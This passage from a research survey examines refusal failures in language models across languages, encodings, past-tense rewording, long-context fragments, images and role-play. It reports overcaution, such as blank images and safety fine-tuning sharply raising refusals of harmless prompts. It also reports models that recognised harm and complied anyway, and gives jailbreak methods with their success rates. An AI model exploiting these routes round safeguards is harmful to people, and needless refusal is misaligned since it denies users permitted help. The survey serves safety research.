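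The commercial models also fetched the page more often for harmful requests in Igbo (73.3%) than in English (39.1%), while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages. Translating the Igbo requests back into English before the models saw them lowered the rate to 50.0%, so most of the increase came from the language rather than from changes of meaning in translation. Writing the Chinese requests in Latin letters raised the rate from 43.9% to 74.4%, though the change of script may also have made the requests harder to understand.

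A last experiment kept the request in English and varied only the language of the answer. The models received a page in another language and were told to answer either in English or in the language of the page. In the commercial models, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the answer had to match the page, and a second judge, GPT-5.5, found a similar rise. Almost all of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where it was 12.3 points. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to write in English. Because the English request was the same each time, a failure to understand it cannot explain the difference. Whether the models refuse seems to depend partly on the language they are about to write in.

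## Requests in encoded or disguised text

Base64, Morse code and ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet keep every character of a request recoverable, but the encoded text looks nothing like the requests in ordinary safety training. Encoded requests are therefore a good test of whether a model's harmlessness depends on a request's meaning or its form, as long as the model can decode them, which many models can't do. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to decode requests written in 19 encodings. Llama-3.1-8B recovered no requests in 12 of the encodings, and Mistral-7B recovered none in 14. When a model fails to refuse text that it can't decode, we learn nothing about its concept of harm.

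### One jailbreak, three failures

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed a disguised request. The prompt gave four unrelated words whose initials spell "bomb" and told the model to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled, without thinking first. Claude wrote "BOMB", began to answer, then stopped and said it could not give detailed instructions.

When someone asks plainly how to make a bomb, Claude refuses at once, by the same kind of path as with bleach and ammonia. The words "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which lead to the harmful-request features.

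When the request is disguised, separate groups of features each pick out the initial of one word and make that letter more likely. Their effects add up to "BOMB" in the output, but nothing inside the model combines them into the idea of a bomb, so Claude at first fails to understand the request. It even had a roughly 10% chance of getting the ending wrong and writing something like "BOMBO".

Once the word "bomb" appears, features for bombs and for a request for instructions are both active, but Claude doesn't connect them. The features for making a bomb remain inactive, and the two most relevant harmful-request features reach only about 30% and 10% of their strength on the plain request. To test whether the missing connection mattered, the researchers artificially activated one of the features for making a bomb at this point. Harmful-request features then became active, and Claude could refuse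 immediately. Activating more general bomb features at various strengths never made refusal the most likely outcome, so knowing the subject of the request was not enough. This is closest to a recognition failure, though the boundary is blurred, since a model that hasn't connected "bomb" with "make one" hasn't fully understood the request either.

Claude next wrote "To make a bomb", mostly by copying and following grammar. The features for making a bomb activated only once the phrase was in Claude's own answer, reaching about 80% of their level on the plain request, but the chance of a refusal at that point was only about 5%. One word later, about 30% of possible continuations still abandoned the answer, but after the first specific detail nearly all of them continued to the end of the clause or sentence. This is an enforcement failure. Claude refused when it began a new sentence, and the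 jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the researchers told Claude to use no punctuation.

The trace covers a single prompt, and the result is sensitive to that prompt's wording. Replacing one of the four words could make Claude likely to refuse as soon as it had written "To make a bomb". The researchers suspect that the new sentence enables refusal mainly through the model's attention, which their method does not trace.

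A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that disguise can also make a model refuse too much. The researchers wrote the word "bomb" as spaced capital letters and also tried a harmless question about how to detect a bomb.

| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refuses | Answers |
| As spaced letters | Refuses | Refuses |
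| As the initials of four words | Starts to answer, then refuses | Answers |

With spaced letters, Claude refused the harmless question in words that wrongly implied the user wanted to build a bomb. The bomb features fed directly into harmful-request features, which also received a large contribution from parts of the model that the method could not interpret. The features for making a bomb played no visible part in the refusals. The researchers speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence and present the work as preliminary. Whatever the cause, Claude's refusal depended on how the prompt spelled a word, which fits the view that harmlessness is many context-bound pieces.

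### Did the guard read the message?

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these kinds of failure on a larger scale. They studied two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which label prompts meant for other models as safe or unsafe. They put JailbreakBench's 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through 19 reversible encodings: 12 ciphers and codes, two that reverse the order of characters or words, and five that change how the text looks, for instance by swapping in lookalike letters or inserting invisible characters.

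Researchers trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it unchanged to a guard model's activations on encoded versions of the prompts. If the probe detects harm in an encoded prompt but the guard still labels it safe, that suggests an enforcement failure. If the probe detects nothing, the guard may not have decoded the message, or the probe may not work on the guard's activations.

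The probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard under an ordinary permutation test. This test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and checks whether the probe does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. But the harmful prompts were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74, and encoding preserves the difference, so a probe could pass the test by detecting length.

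The remedy is to shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length. Suppose 8 of 10 long prompts are harmful, but only 2 of 10 short ones. A probe that responds only to length has an AUC of 0.8, which looks impressive because ordinary shuffling gives scores around 0.5. Shuffling within each length group always leaves 8 harmful prompts among the long ones and 2 among the short ones, so the probe's shuffled scores are also 0.8, the same as its real score. With this control, only 6 encodings passed for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard.

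The next control used the encodings that the guards' base models, the general models underneath them, could not decode at all. If the guards can't decode these either, anything the probe detects there must be something other than the content. The researchers set a floor at

floor = mean AUC on undecodable encodings + 2 standard deviations

and required every other encoding to beat it. Four passed for each guard. The floor removed what had been the largest result in the study, a simple letter-shift cipher on which Llama Guard seemed to represent the harm in 77 of 100 prompts while blocking none. It would have been a spectacular enforcement failure, but the base model couldn't read that cipher.

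The probe had been trained on the plain-text version of every test prompt, so it might have recognized a particular prompt in disguise without detecting harm. The researchers therefore trained it on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Training on the same prompts had raised AUC by 0.15 to 0.24 for several lightly disguised encodings and by close to zero for the undecodable ones. This boost is a flaw in the measurement, but it also suggests that the guards represent a lightly disguised prompt much as they represent the original.

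| Control added | Encodings that pass, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings that pass, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling within similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Test prompts held out | 3 | 4 |

A separate check on the guards' verdicts removed one of WildGuard's four encodings. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts in that encoding, but 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts introduced by the same sentence announcing an encoding.

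Clear signs of enforcement failure remained only for text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of 100 harmful prompts written this way, and WildGuard blocked 71. The probe detected harm in about 8 per 100 that Llama Guard let through and 7 per 100 that WildGuard let through. These figures were 17 and 23 before the researchers held out the test prompts.

Even these small numbers may be partly noise. The probe counts a prompt as harmful if it scores above three quarters of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so it wrongly flags a quarter of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 4 of Llama Guard's 17 misses and 7 of WildGuard's 29 by chance. Only Llama Guard's result is above that level. Zhang and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds, because a probe tends to miss some real cases among prompts it was not trained on.

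Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any true cipher, but the researchers could not tell whether the guards had read the content, because the probe did not work well enough on these prompts. They count these cases as unmeasured, not as comprehension failures, since a guard might hold the content in a form that a linear probe can't detect. They also did not intervene on the activations, so their evidence is only correlational. The guards only classify prompts, while a chat model also has to decide what to write, so its refusals could fail at different points.

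### When the model has learned the cipher

Ciphers are a fairer test when the model can read them. Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and an attacker can use this to teach the model a cipher, then train it to answer harmful requests in that cipher. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, reproduced such attacks on Llama-3.1-70B to test defences. They used a large model because smaller ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version, reasoned too poorly in cipher for the attack to work. OpenAI's moderation filter, which screens text for harmful content, caught almost none of the enciphered requests.

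The researchers then trained linear probes on the fine-tuned models' activations. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on ciphers, even though the models could read them. Adding examples from one cipher family to its training data improved it sharply, and adding more families improved it further. The final probe detected 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three ciphers absent from its training data, one of them from a new family.

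Youstra and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents harm independently of the cipher. However, all the enciphered prompts in their training and test data were harmful, and all the harmless prompts were in plain text. A probe could therefore do very well by learning that enciphered text is harmful. This shortcut would explain the sudden improvement after the first cipher family. It would also explain why they could remove the probe's direction, train a new probe on what was left, and repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy, since the difference between enciphered and plain text probably affects activations in many ways.

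The plain-text probe's failure is also hard to interpret. The attack had trained these models to answer harmful requests in cipher, which may have changed how they represent such requests. A harm signal could also have remained, but at a shifted level, as it seems to in some low-resource languages, and a fixed threshold would miss it. A cleaner experiment would teach a model a cipher using only harmless text, then test a plain-text probe on harmful and harmless enciphered requests.

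### Asking about the past

Some disguises only reword a request, so the model has nothing to decode. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attempt as a success if any rewording got a harmful answer.

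| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A single past-tense attempt got GPT-4o to comply with 57% of the requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, the success rates within 20 attempts were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

Every model in the table understands the past tense, so comprehension cannot be the problem. But the rewording slightly changes the meaning, since a question about how people once did something could come from a historian, and a model with a good general concept of harm might reasonably treat it more leniently. The models went wrong by giving details that would be just as useful to an attacker today. o1-preview and o1-mini reason before they answer, and in summaries of that reasoning they often acknowledged that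 the request might be harmful, then answered because the question was historical. That looks more like a failure to enforce a rule than a failure to recognize harm, although the o1 models' answers also tended to be less specific.

Later models had the same weakness. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were particularly vulnerable to past-tense questions. Both refused a direct request about promoting racism but gave detailed information when asked which tactics had been most effective in the past.

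In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied why past-tense rewording works in four open models, where it succeeded on 28% to 51% of requests. They compared the components involved in successful and failed attempts, and found a small set of attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) involved only in the successful ones. Disabling these heads lowered the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on some of these heads told past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy.

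The researchers conclude that the models recognize the harm but that the attention heads for tense keep refusal from activating. Their experiments support the claim about the heads better than the claim about recognition, because they did not measure a harmfulness signal on the reworded requests. Disabling the heads also had a modest effect, which suggests that much of the mechanism is elsewhere in the models.

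Training can close this gap, but it also makes models refuse more harmless requests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture with 5% past-tense refusals, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Park and colleagues found a larger increase in Qwen2.5-7B. With 30% past-tense refusals in the mixture, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 98.5% of a set of difficult harmless prompts, up from 12.9%. Their own method, which dampens the attention heads for tense during fine-tuning, left the attack with an 8% success rate and needless refusals at 70.5%. These models seem largely to have learned to refuse more requests in general. If they had only needed to apply an existing concept of harm to the past tense, a few examples might have been enough.

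### Aims scattered through a long text

A request can also be harmful even if no single part of it states the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the study mentioned at the start, split each of 100 harmful requests into incomplete pieces and ended every prompt with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. In the simplest version, the model had to combine two pieces. In another, it had to follow a chain of three, and in the hardest, it had to infer an unstated idea that connected four.

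Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 60%, 54% and 52% for the three versions when the prompt contained only the pieces. When the pieces were scattered through 64,000 tokens of text from books, the average shares fell to 45%, 41% and 40%. The models varied widely. In the long texts, GPT-5.2 responded safely 75% to 82% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 2% to 14% of the time.

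To check whether the models could reconstruct the requests, the researchers split up harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. For the hardest version in the longest texts, it reconstructed every harmless aim, so it could evidently put the pieces together, but it responded safely to only 40% of the harmful requests. The safety scores might overstate how safe the models are, because the researchers counted every response that didn't fully serve the harmful aim as safe, including confused ones.

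*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* also uses GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning to sort its failures into two kinds. In the first, roughly a recognition failure, the model put the pieces together but did not identify the result as harmful. In the second, roughly an enforcement failure, it gave a warning and then complied. The table shows how these failures changed when the researchers let the model reason for longer, in texts of 16,000 tokens.

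| Reasoning effort | Safe responses | Harm not identified | Warned, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually failed because it did not recognize the request's aim as harmful, and these failures fell the most as it reasoned for longer. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model represents, so in some of these cases the model may have represented the harm without writing it down. Still, it could identify most of these aims as harmful when it could reason for longer.

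This resembles the acronym jailbreak, in which Claude connected "bomb" with "make" only after writing the phrase itself. Longer reasoning may help for the same reason, by letting the model state the aim in plain words, where it reliably recognizes harm. In the longest texts, high reasoning effort raised the larger GPT-oss-120b's safe responses from 12% to 63%, but the model still carried out more than a third of the harmful aims.

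## Harm shown in images

The disguised requests described so far all reach the model as text. Safety training covers images less well. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that unsafe examples with images are harder to collect than unsafe text. Models that accept images therefore inherit most of their refusals from the language model inside them, which learned to refuse by training on text.

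### How a language model reads a picture

In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe a common way to build such a model. Developers take a finished vision encoder and a finished language model, freeze both, and train only the projector on captioned images to reduce

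L = −log P(caption | projected image vectors)

Developers then fine-tune the combined model to follow instructions about images. The loss is low whenever the language model can write the right caption, even if a photograph of a bomb produces different vectors from the word "bomb". A model could therefore learn to name what a picture shows without the picture triggering the refusals it learned from text.

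Yang and colleagues found that in a version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

### Separating the picture from the question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested how much refusal depends on the image and how much on the words beside it. They used ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six were language models with vision added later, and four were natively multimodal, meaning their developers released them as models of both text and images.

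The researchers took 472 harmful requests and combined three kinds of question with eight image options. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image options were no image, a blank square, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the text of the harmful request shown as an image in three styles. GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals. The table shows the average refusal rate across the ten models for the most informative combinations.

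| Question | No image | Harmless photograph | Harmful picture | Harmful request as an image of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | 92.6% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| An unrelated harmless question | 2.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| The neutral instruction | not reported | not reported | 65.3% | 87.5% |

All ten models refused the images of text more often than the harmful pictures when given the neutral instruction. The difference was largest in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 61.7% of the images of text and 10.4% of the pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text the model reads from an image.

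The evidence from the unrelated questions is weaker than it looks. A harmless question can deserve an answer whatever picture comes with it, so a low refusal rate on these questions is not a safety failure. A harmless photograph also produced nearly as many refusals as a harmful picture, so the refusals were not mostly a reaction to harm.

The neutral instruction is a better test because the image supplies the harmful aim. With it, the models refused about two thirds of the harmful pictures, and only GLM refused fewer than half. Harm shown in a picture can evidently trigger refusal even when the prompt contains no harmful words.

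The comparison with images of text is also not quite fair, because a picture may only suggest a request that the text states in full. A picture of someone typing, for instance, might not convey fraud. The researchers also chose these 472 requests because at least eight of the ten models refused them as plain text, which favours text in the comparison.

Differences in comprehension probably contribute too. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested how well models understand text shown as an image. Compared with plain text, accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.1 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but it fell much more in some other models. Pictures of things are harder to understand than pictures of text. When *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in a question with images, most of the lost accuracy came from failures to recognize natural visual concepts, and much less came from the use of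 images as such.

### Answers that are harmful in themselves

Models should answer harmless questions, so a low refusal rate doesn't always mean a model is unsafe. Counting harmful answers avoids this problem. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six models that accept video. When a harmful video came with an openly harmful question, the models refused 53.1% of the time and gave harmful answers 35.8% of the time. With a harmless-sounding question on the same topic, refusals fell to 14.2% and harmful answers rose to 48.3%. The remaining answers were safe but not refusals.

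The models correctly labeled four main attributes of each video between 81% and 96% of the time, and the most accurate models were not consistently safer. Failures to recognize what the videos showed therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the harmful answers.

The researchers also measured a refusal signal inside the six models. In every model, the signal was weaker for a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question than for a harmful question in text alone, but that comparison changes both the question and the medium. Adding a harmful video to a harmless-sounding question raised the signal in four models and slightly lowered it in two. There was no harmless video for comparison, so some of these changes could come from adding any video.

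Harmful answers fell to 0.8% when a prompt made the models describe harmful elements in words before deciding whether to answer. The models could therefore identify the harm when told to look for it. However, the prompt also told them to refuse based on what they found, so it supplied part of the connection they lacked between recognizing harm and refusing.

### When any image changes the answer

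Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) attached a blank image to three sets of harmless prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Refusals of ordinary prompts stayed at 2%, but refusals of borderline ones rose from 12% to 63%. Refusals of harmless prompts on the same topics as harmful ones rose from 3% to 36%. The wording was identical with and without the image, so a refusal rule based only on meaning would not produce this result.

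Other models become less cautious with images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presented moral scenarios as text, captions and images. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused the text and caption versions but almost never the image versions. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a visual cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher.

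### The search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues then searched the language model inside each of their ten models for neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is a single number computed within a layer, and each model has roughly a million candidates. The researchers ran the search once with typed requests and once with images, mostly real photographs, paired with the neutral instruction. It had three steps:

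1. They trained linear probes to separate harmful inputs that the model had refused from harmless ones that it had answered. The neurons that differed most between the two groups became candidates, about 2,000 per model.
2. They tested the 500 strongest candidates one at a time. While the model processed harmful inputs, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average on harmless inputs and measured how much the probability of starting with a refusal fell.
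3. They disabled the confirmed neurons and repeated the search, for up to three rounds, because other neurons can compensate when one is disabled. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons.

Changing almost any neuron can shift the output a little, so in the second step they compared each candidate with 300 control neurons:

Z = (average fall for the candidate − average fall for controls) / standard deviation for controls

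If changing a candidate neuron lowered the probability of refusal by 0.05, and changing the controls lowered it by an average of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, Z would be 4. The researchers kept candidates whose effects remained significant after correcting for the number of neurons tested.

The search found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, with an average of 88. The search for visual safety neurons covered one more type of component but found only 0 to 9 per model, or 40 across all ten models.

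Disabling the text neurons lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, with little effect on general abilities. But in a few models, the neurons seemed to control the stock phrases of refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, disabling them removed many phrases such as "I cannot", but GPT-4o still classified most of the new answers as refusals.

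Disabling the visual neurons reduced refusals by a median of 17 points on images like those used to find them. It had no consistent effect on new harmful images, where refusals rose by 5 points on average. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images used to find the neurons, so the neurons may respond to peculiarities of that dataset.

Part of the mechanism seems to be shared. Disabling the *text* neurons also reduced refusals of harmful pictures with the neutral instruction, by 20 points on average from a starting rate of 65%. In Qwen3.5-9B, these refusals fell by 32.7 points, while refusals of direct harmful requests fell by 8.0. Neurons found with text alone therefore help models refuse pictures, although most of those refusals remained without them.

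The small number of visual neurons also does not show that visual safety is absent. The search tested neurons individually, so it could miss a mechanism in which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little. It did not cover the vision encoder or the projector. The count of zero for GLM is uninformative because the model refused only 5.7% of the images in the search, which left almost no refusals to explain. Li and colleagues themselves describe visual safety as diffuse, not absent.

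### Five directions against fifty

In the second part of their case, the researchers found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs at a chosen layer, removed increasing numbers of them, and counted how many refusals disappeared. They report that the effect for text levels off after about five directions, while the effect for images keeps growing up to at least 50.

For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell, and how much of that fall remains after subtracting the fall caused by removing random directions.

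| Directions removed | Text: total fall | Text: beyond random | Images: total fall | Images: beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 33 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 28 |

Five text directions removed hardly any refusals, so they cannot contain most of what makes this model refuse text. For images, one direction had nearly as much effect as fifty after subtracting the random effect. The figures 5 and 50 show where the raw effects stop growing, not how many directions refusal depends on.

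In three other models, the raw effect for images also grew as the number of directions increased from 5 to 50. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, it rose from 7 to 42 points. Without random controls, it is hard to know how much of this growth is specific to safety. The weak result for text does not necessarily conflict with the single refusal direction described earlier, because Arditi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on refusal and ablated it at every layer.

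### A text direction that works on pictures

D'Incà and colleagues tested more directly whether text and images share a refusal signal. They computed a refusal direction from typed prompts alone, then used it to steer models as they captioned safe and unsafe images. At first, steering also made the models refuse to caption many safe images. Activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly along the refusal direction, which hid the difference between them.

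To remove what all images had in common, the researchers averaged a model's activations on plain images in random colours and subtracted the result:

c = h − (average activation on coloured images)

They then pushed an activation towards refusal only if c·r was positive, where r is the refusal direction. Suppose an unsafe image scores 6 along r, a safe one scores 4, and the coloured images average 5. Without the subtraction, both images would get the push, because both scores are positive. Subtracting the average leaves 1 for the unsafe image and −1 for the safe one, so only the unsafe one gets the push.

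| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, after | Safe images refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Before steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images. When steered without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of them. The method barely changed four models' accuracy on a general test of image understanding, but it lowered Qwen3.5's from 50.8% to 38.2%.

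A direction computed without any images separated unsafe images from safe ones, and pushing the model along it caused refusals. This selectivity is strong evidence against entirely separate mechanisms for text and images, although the direction measures refusal and may not represent harm itself. As in some low-resource languages, the signal seems to be present but shifted to a level where it does not work properly. Refusing to caption an unsafe image is not always better behavior, since a moderator might need the caption.

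The component that all images share might also help explain why a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more often. This is speculation, because outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations.

### Narrowing the modality gap

If image vectors trigger refusal poorly because they are far from text vectors, moving them closer should make models safer. Yang and colleagues first compared a handful of older open models and found that those with a larger distance between image and text vectors, called the modality gap, gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 for the gap after pretraining. With so few models, other differences between them could easily produce such correlations.

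Their experiment is more informative. While training the projector, they added a penalty for the distance between image and text vectors:

L_total = L + α × (average squared distance between image and text vectors)

Here L is the original captioning loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method uses no safety examples, so any improvement should come from refusals that the language model already had.

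In LLaVA-1.5, the penalty lowered unsafe answers by up to 16.3 percentage points on one set of images. The average rate of unsafe answers across all tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The underlying language model answered unsafely only 12.4% of the time when the requests were given as text, so narrowing the gap recovered about 15% of the safety lost by adding images. Two other models improved more. The rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6% in ShareGPT4V and, on a smaller set of tests, from 54.4% to 30.1% in MiniGPT-4.

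On FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as images of text, the penalty barely changed LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers, from 59.0% to 58.8%, but lowered ShareGPT4V's from 46.9% to 35.1%. The gap thus appears to be one of several causes of unsafe answers. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) similarly finds that the gap has no single consequence or remedy across tasks.

### Pointing instead of answering

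Refusal can also fail when the image and question stay the same and only the form of the answer changes. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied visual grounding, in which a model answers by marking a point or box on an image. They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the model had to answer in words or by marking a location. One pair asked where in a room someone could use drugs without staff noticing.

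Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused directly harmful requests an average of 62.9% of the time when answering in words, but only 19.4% when they had to mark a location. For questions that invited social stereotypes, the averages were 75.9% and 16.7%. Some of the missing refusals were clear enforcement failures, in which a model reasoned that it should refuse but answered anyway. On the stereotype questions, VisionReasoner-7B argued for refusal in its written reasoning 64.5% of the time, yet it marked a location more than 99% of the time.

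The researchers then fine-tuned two models on a small number of refusals, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary location tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they also varied the form of the refusals. The table shows refusals of directly harmful requests.

| Safety examples in training | Refused in words | Refused when asked for a location |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Word answers only | 86.5% | 1.8% |
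| Location requests only | 95.6% | 94.2% |

Training on word answers did not carry over to locations, but training on location requests carried over to words. The failure to carry over partly reflects the training mixture, which contained 1,548 ordinary location tasks and no refusals of location requests, so the model may have learned always to mark something. The mixture also had only 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the location-only version. Location-only training also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests in a separate test from 15.3% to 55.0%.

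Shayegani and colleagues also measured how far training on the full mixture moved activations along a refusal direction computed from text. They scaled the direction so that the average harmless text prompt scored 0 and the average harmful one scored 1. In VisionReasoner-7B, harmful location requests moved from 0.08 to 0.49, while harmless ones moved only from 0.04 to 0.11. In Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful ones moved from 0.23 to 0.56 and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25.

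These measurements help locate the change. The vision encoder and projector stayed frozen during training, so each image entered the language model as the same vectors as before, and the language model learned to respond to them differently. The measurements do not show that the movement caused the new refusals, because the researchers did not intervene on the direction.

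## Role-play, fiction and professional framing

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character, or to write part of a story or a professional report, and includes the harmful request in ordinary English. The model doesn't have to decode, translate or piece together the request, so a failure to understand it can't explain why the model answers.

A fictional or professional setting can change who is probably asking and what they will do with the answer, so a model that is somewhat less strict in these settings may be showing good judgment. Putting a request in the past tense can have the same effect, but encoding it in a cipher or translating it does not.

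### Harm at the request and at the start of the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took 920 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Many of the probe studies lacked this control. They then placed both versions in four wrappers, blocks of text that cast the model as an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator in a security exercise or a historian of security breaches.

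Inside the models, they compared harmful and harmless requests at two places: the tokens of the request itself, and the few template tokens that open the model's turn, which are the last thing it reads before writing. Let r be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages for plain prompts, and δ the same difference inside a wrapper. The score is

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped requests differ along the original line as strongly as the plain ones did, and 0 means they don't differ along it at all. For example, if r = (4, 0) and δ = (3, 2), the score is 12/16 = 0.75. The researchers call this score harmfulness retention when they measure it at the request, and refusal transfer when they measure it at the start of the answer.

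The table shows AdvBench results averaged over the four wrappers. The scores come from the last quarter of each model's layers. Retention covers requests that the model refused in plain form but stopped refusing in the wrapper.

| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, role-play | Retention at the request | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
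| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases |

The HarmBench results were similar, with retention between 0.79 and 0.88 and transfer between 0.09 and 0.25 where the refusal was lost. Gemma's 52.7% is probably too low, because the researchers detected these refusals mainly by matching phrases. In a later run on 257 AdvBench requests, which used language models as judges, Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain versions.

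Retention was nearly the same whether a model kept refusing a request or answered it. In Llama, it was 0.83 for the requests it kept refusing and 0.80 for those it answered. Transfer, however, was at least twice as high when the model kept refusing. This pattern looks like an enforcement failure, and it fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

The gap between the two places is less striking than it looks, however. These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request cannot alter the activations on it, which guarantees part of the retention. Transfer is also partly a measure of the behaviour it is meant to explain. With plain prompts, the model refuses one request and answers its counterpart, and the difference at the start of the answer will reflect that. If a wrapper leads the model to answer both, the difference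 should shrink whatever the cause. A smaller problem is that the plain prompts for Llama and the Qwen models included a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, but Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

The security-exercise wrapper reduced refusals less in a larger model. They fell from 95.0% to 64.8% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 87.9% to 8.5% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Written reasoning helped much less than model size did. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 97.4% of wrapped AdvBench requests without reasoning and to 91.1% with it.

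### Persona, scenario and instructions

To find out which parts of a wrapper matter, Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into a persona (the role assigned to the model), a scenario (the situation that introduces the request) and a suffix (the task, rules and output instructions that follow it). They tested all eight combinations of these parts. The results are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and the four wrappers.

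| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
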